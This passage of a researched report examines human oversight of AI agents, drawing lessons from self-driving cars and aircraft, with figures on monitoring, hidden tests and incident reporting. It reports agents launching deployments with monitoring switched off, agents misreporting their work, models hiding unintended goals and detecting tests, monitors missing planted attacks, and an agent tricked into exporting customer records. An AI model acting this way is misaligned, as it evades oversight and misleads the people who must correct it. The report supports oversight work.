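|---|---|---|
| Execution | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase | Anthropic |
| Execution | Agents did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday in research | OpenAI |
| Review | Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 | Anthropic |
| Review | People received 0.001–0.01% of internal coding runs for review (calculated from company figures) | OpenAI |
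| Decisions | AI "leads" 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier | Anthropic |

Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People on the safety review team therefore read at most about one in a million. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce, but an engineer who is checking whether the code works may not notice an agent doing something it should not.

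The 26 per cent is easier to misread. "Leads" means that an agent does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take this to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They write later that people still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. They also describe a project at Anthropic in which agents designed every experiment and people chose only the direction, so the division of work between people and agents is changing.

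Companies want agents to run with less human input mainly because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session, that is eight hours of waiting and two of work. Making the agent twice as fast would save one hour, while removing the waiting would save eight. Companies also fear falling behind, because they expect that models will help build their successors and that a small early lead will grow.

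Both companies use other safeguards in place of the missing human checks. Automated monitors cover most internal activity, and Anthropic says people nearly always complete their reviews within a week. Both have let Apollo test their monitors by planting misbehaviour in real agent transcripts. Anthropic used some of Apollo's results to strengthen the classifier in Claude Code, which then missed 7 per cent of these attacks, down from 12 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

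Supervisors need to stop an agent quickly after detecting a problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company did not end the run until 2.5 hours later. An agent can do a great deal in that time. Pausing a suspicious run during the review would remove most of the danger, though it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

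Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a surge of flags. If an incident produced 5,000 and people kept reviewing their usual 50 a week, they would need almost two years. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because people could review more than usual, and a company could stop the agents or bring in more reviewers. But the company still needs to plan for a surge, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

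According to the report, companies expect agents to run AI research without people in the loop by 2027 or 2028. That forecast may combine two different things, agents becoming able to run the research and companies removing people from it. OpenAI has said that AI could improve itself "even while people remain involved", so a company could reach the technical milestone and still keep people in charge of some decisions. It is uncertain whether a company would do so with competitors moving faster. The report calls for the US government to set a standard for what companies must disclose, which seems reasonable when nearly all the evidence comes from voluntary statements.

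### What carries over from cars and aircraft

Most agents can pause, so the takeover times measured in driving do not apply to them. But a paused agent can get in other people's way, like a robotaxi stopped at a junction. An agent that has locked a file its team needs should release the file before it pauses.

Supervisors can also copy an agent's work and try a repair on the copy, or return to a saved version. A pilot can't do either with an aircraft in flight. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight irreversible ones.

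Copies have the same faults, though. Rivers reports that Waymo had to recall its entire fleet when its cars drove into closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Twenty agents that use the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, and a monitor built on that model may miss the mistake too. Two pilots with the same training can also share a misunderstanding, as the crew did at Nagoya, but they are less alike than two copies of a program.

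Agents can also do harm in more places. A car can hit only what is near it, while an agent with the right access can send messages, spend money and delete data on several services within seconds, as the PocketOS case showed. Some agents can also start others. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. A supervisor who watches only the original agent may therefore miss most of what is happening.

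The out-of-the-loop problem is probably worse for someone supervising several agents than for a driver, who has only one road to follow. A person with four agents has to remember four histories and may not have checked one of the agents for hours. No experiment in the driving literature had people supervise four cars at once, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Mode confusion carries over too, for example in Claude Code. By June 2026, about 48 per cent of active command-line users had saved a rule that let the agent run almost any command without asking. Anthropic suspends these rules while the classifier is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. One engineer in Vorwerck's account turns the classifier off for work on live systems so that he can check each action by hand. A user who does the same but has forgotten an old rule could end up with neither the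 classifier nor a prompt. The display should list any such rules when the user switches modes.

An agent may misreport its work, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check the airspeed indicator, which works independently of it. Testing agents in advance doesn't remove the problem. Pistillo and colleagues write that models are getting better at hiding goals their developers did not intend and at recognising when they are being tested.

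Supervisors can still check an agent's report against independent logs and test results, but this takes time. If checking raises the average time per answer in the earlier example from four minutes to six, one person can keep up with fewer than 20 agents instead of fewer than 30.

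## Testing whether a handover works

A staffing plan assumes that a supervisor who gets a request will handle it correctly. Only a test can show whether that is true, and the test has to resemble the real job closely enough that people make their usual mistakes.

### Designing the test

Suppose a company wants to test how well its engineers supervise an agent that maintains the customer database. The tester should start by writing down the failure the engineers are meant to prevent, such as the agent deleting live customer records before anyone stops it. A goal like "check that oversight works" is too vague, because almost any result could count as a pass.

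The participants should be the people who will do the job, including new staff and the night shift. Researchers often have to use whoever is available. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), a simulator study of how people resume driving after texting, had a small sample of mostly young students and did not account for their driving experience.

Participants then need time to settle into a routine. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each driver took control nine times in a simulator, always 30 to 60 seconds after the session began. This is an efficient way to compare levels of traffic or distraction, but after a minute a driver has hardly begun to lose track of the road. Longer drives help only partly. *Your Interface, Your Control* used longer automated stretches in one experiment, and some participants could still guess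 roughly when the takeover would come. The engineers should work with the agent as they ordinarily would for several weeks before the test.

The tester then plants one rare event without announcing it, such as a command that would delete live records. The system must intercept the command so it can never run. Staff can agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. In a test of silent failures, the agent should present the command as routine.

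The tester should measure four things, because an engineer can do well on one and badly on another:

| Measure | Question in this test | How an engineer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did she recognise the danger? | She approves the command without reading it |
| Time | Did she act before any records would have been lost? | She stops the agent a minute too late |
| Quality of action | Did she stop the right thing? | She shuts down the whole database, and the website with it |
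| Recovery | Was the agent safe to restart? | She leaves its faulty plan in place, and it tries again |

The test also needs harmless requests that look unusual. Otherwise an engineer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Three numbers that can mislead

An average response time usually covers only the people who responded. If 95 of 100 drivers take over in 2 seconds and five never do, the reported average is 2 seconds. If all 100 take over in 4 seconds with another design, that design looks twice as slow, but it is safer if drivers have 10 seconds to take over.

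Companies that test self-driving cars often count disengagements, the times the automation switches off or a person takes over. The count may fall because the machine has improved, but also because it no longer detects when it has reached its limits, people have stopped stepping in, or the company has moved to easier roads. An accidental tap on the brake can also be counted the same as a takeover that prevents a crash.

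Approval rates also don't show whether an engineer is refusing the right requests. Suppose 3 per cent of an agent's requests deserve refusal. An engineer who refuses exactly those approves 97 per cent of requests. An engineer who refuses 3 per cent at random has the same approval rate but lets through 97 per cent of the bad requests. A tester can tell the two apart by planting requests that are already known to be good or bad.

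### What 300 clean trials prove

If a handover fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a handover fails 1 per cent of the time, 300 trials will all succeed about 5 per cent of the time. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

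| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |

Supporting a claim that at most one in 10,000 handovers fails takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have a 26 per cent chance of failing this test. Running 47,500 trials and allowing one failure would reduce the chance of rejecting it to about 8 per cent.

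The trials also have to be independent. Ten trials on each of 30 people provide less information than 300 independent trials, since someone who misses one dangerous command is likely to miss others. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 300 trials provide as much information as about 107 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. People also stop being surprised when trials are repeated, so a test with 300 real surprises needs about 300 people.

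Few companies could test 30,000 people with a surprise handover, but they can test the person and the fallback separately. If the person fails in at most 5 per cent of handovers, and the fallback fails in at most 0.2 per cent of those cases, both fail in at most one in 10,000 handovers. Supporting the first figure takes 59 trials with people without a failure. Supporting the second takes about 1,500 runs of the fallback without a failure, which need no participants. Each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined claim is only about 90 per cent.

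The fallback runs must cover the conditions in which people fail. Fog that hides a stopped lorry from the driver may also hide it from the car's camera, so a fallback tested only in clear weather could look much safer than it is. The 5 per cent figure may also be optimistic, since 28 per cent of drivers crashed in Victor's test-track experiments.

### Simulator, test track, road or hidden test

Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous event exactly without hurting anyone, so they are good for comparing designs. They are less reliable for estimating how many seconds a driver needs on the road. In *Transition to manual: Comparing simulator with on-road control transitions*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) found that drivers generally resumed control faster on a real motorway than in the simulator, although the times in the two settings were strongly correlated. None of these takeovers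 was urgent, so the study does not show how the settings compare in an emergency.

*Your Interface, Your Control* suggests that the difference could be reversed in everyday driving, where requests are rarer. Both could be right, since people in a road experiment are also expecting requests. Results from real cars vary too. Liang and colleagues cite manufacturers' tests in which the average takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one company to 3.10 seconds at another.

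On a test track, drivers feel real braking and steering, and researchers can use a soft obstacle to test what happens when the automation fails without warning. But the drivers know they are on a track, and each run needs a car, a crew and a closed road.

Field studies show how people behave without staged hazards. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, that compared cars with partial automation to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. It found that partial automation did not lower crash rates. Crash rates measure safety more directly than reaction times do, but the study covered older models from two carmakers and can't show which part of a handover went wrong.

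For software agents, a test with a known right answer can be hidden in a supervisor's real work. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command used this method, although on projects built for the study. Suppose 150 supervisors each see 200 prompts a day, and their company plants one dangerous command per person every ten working days. The company would collect 300 results in four weeks, and only 1 prompt in 2,000 would be a test, which is probably rare enough not to keep people unusually alert. The planted commands have to vary because supervisors may warn each other.

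### What the BlueCruise investigation could not find out

Tests can't cover every failure, so investigators also need good records of real crashes. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that no federal rule required Ford to record whether the automation was on. Ford recorded some data voluntarily, but the data had large gaps.

In the San Antonio crash, the car's BlueCruise module saved nothing. Ford suggested that the power might have failed, but the hazard lights were flashing after the crash. A separate programme that sent driving data to Ford had stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In the Philadelphia crash, the module saved only the last two seconds, which was too little to show how the car ahead had moved. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool to read the data. Without that help and the tool, police could not have determined whether BlueCruise was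 on.

Ford also learned of the crashes late. It found out about the first nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum, and about the second roughly a month afterwards, when the NTSB asked. Its cars did not alert the company when an airbag went off.

Carmakers' crash totals can't be used to rank their systems by safety, because they partly reflect which companies find out about their crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which accounted for 83 per cent of its reports, while Ford almost never learned of a crash that way.

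The NTSB (2026) recommended requiring new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and to record when the system was available or engaged, what alerts it gave and whether it had a fault. A federal rule from 2024 lengthened crash recordings from 5 to 20 seconds but added no data about automation. NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

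### The US crash-reporting order

Carmakers report these crashes under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and either someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. A tow alone no longer makes a crash reportable for partial automation, though it still does for more automated cars.

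Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash that happened just after the driver took over. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the window for this reason and also mentions possible mode confusion. In the notice, published in May, NHTSA said it would keep the order as it is, asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for three years, and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

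NHTSA rejected requests to collect data on mileage or near misses, partly because of the extra work for companies. It uses the order to spot possible defects, and can ask for mileage when it investigates one. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports without the number of miles or handovers. Ten crashes would be alarming after a thousand handovers but might not be after a million.

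Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the description of the crash. Tesla blacked out all three in its reports on the two cars that had stopped on motorways.

### What an agent incident report should record

Records of agent failures have even larger gaps. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the public collections they used recorded the following facts:

| Missing fact | Why it matters |
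|---|---|
| How much the agent could do without a person | The same model may be safe with one setup and dangerous with another |
| How many actions it took after the last human input | A long gap gives people less chance to notice a mistake |
| Whether it had to stop for approval before the harm | A missing approval step needs a different remedy from one that a person clicked through |
| Whether anyone could undo the result | A backup may have mattered more than a faster stop |
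| Who was harmed | The victim may never have used the agent or had any way to stop it |

Someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The agent did not need approval for the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. These details suggest adding an approval step rather than training staff to read the log, since they would have seen the entry too late to stop the export.

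Reports should also record when the problem began, when someone noticed it, when they tried to stop the agent and when it stopped. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the company needs better monitoring or a better stop control. Companies may resist publishing these details because of the risk of lawsuits or security problems, but they could share the details with a regulator in confidence.

Wang and colleagues sorted incidents into only two levels of autonomy because reports rarely gave enough detail for more. Incidents where someone approved a plan in advance were therefore grouped with those where someone saw only a summary afterwards. For future tests, they suggest changing how the agent is set up while keeping the model and task the same, and checking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

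### What the rules accept as proof

Tests of driver monitoring are the most concrete. Besides its limits on looking away, Euro NCAP requires cars to detect a phone held at several places on the steering wheel, including just below the driver's view through the windscreen. The IIHS has a driver hold a phone-shaped object, and it hangs a weight on the wheel to see whether the car mistakes it for a driver's hand. According to the NTSB, the United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA is researching one, but the standards body SAE International showed no interest in helping.

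These protocols test whether the car notices an inattentive driver, but not whether the driver then avoids the obstacle. In the United States, a carmaker can sell partial automation that depends on an attentive driver without first proving that drivers stay attentive.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

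Providers will have to assess and document their oversight measures, but Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate or require them to test whether people catch errors. A company could install a stop button and train its staff without finding out whether anyone would press it in time.

US law on clinical decision support has a similar gap. Under a 2016 law, some of this software does not count as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance is that developers should explain the software's inputs and logic. In the 2022 version, the agency reasoned that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review. But the exemption does not require evidence that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The radiologists in the mammography experiment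 could examine every image themselves and still followed many wrong suggestions.

Regulators could close these gaps by asking for the results of a hidden test, including who took part, how rare the planted failures were, and how many people stopped them in time. Such tests would be expensive for small developers, so it makes sense to require them only where a missed error could cause serious harm. Companies would also have to repeat the tests after major updates, because people may check a more reliable version less carefully.
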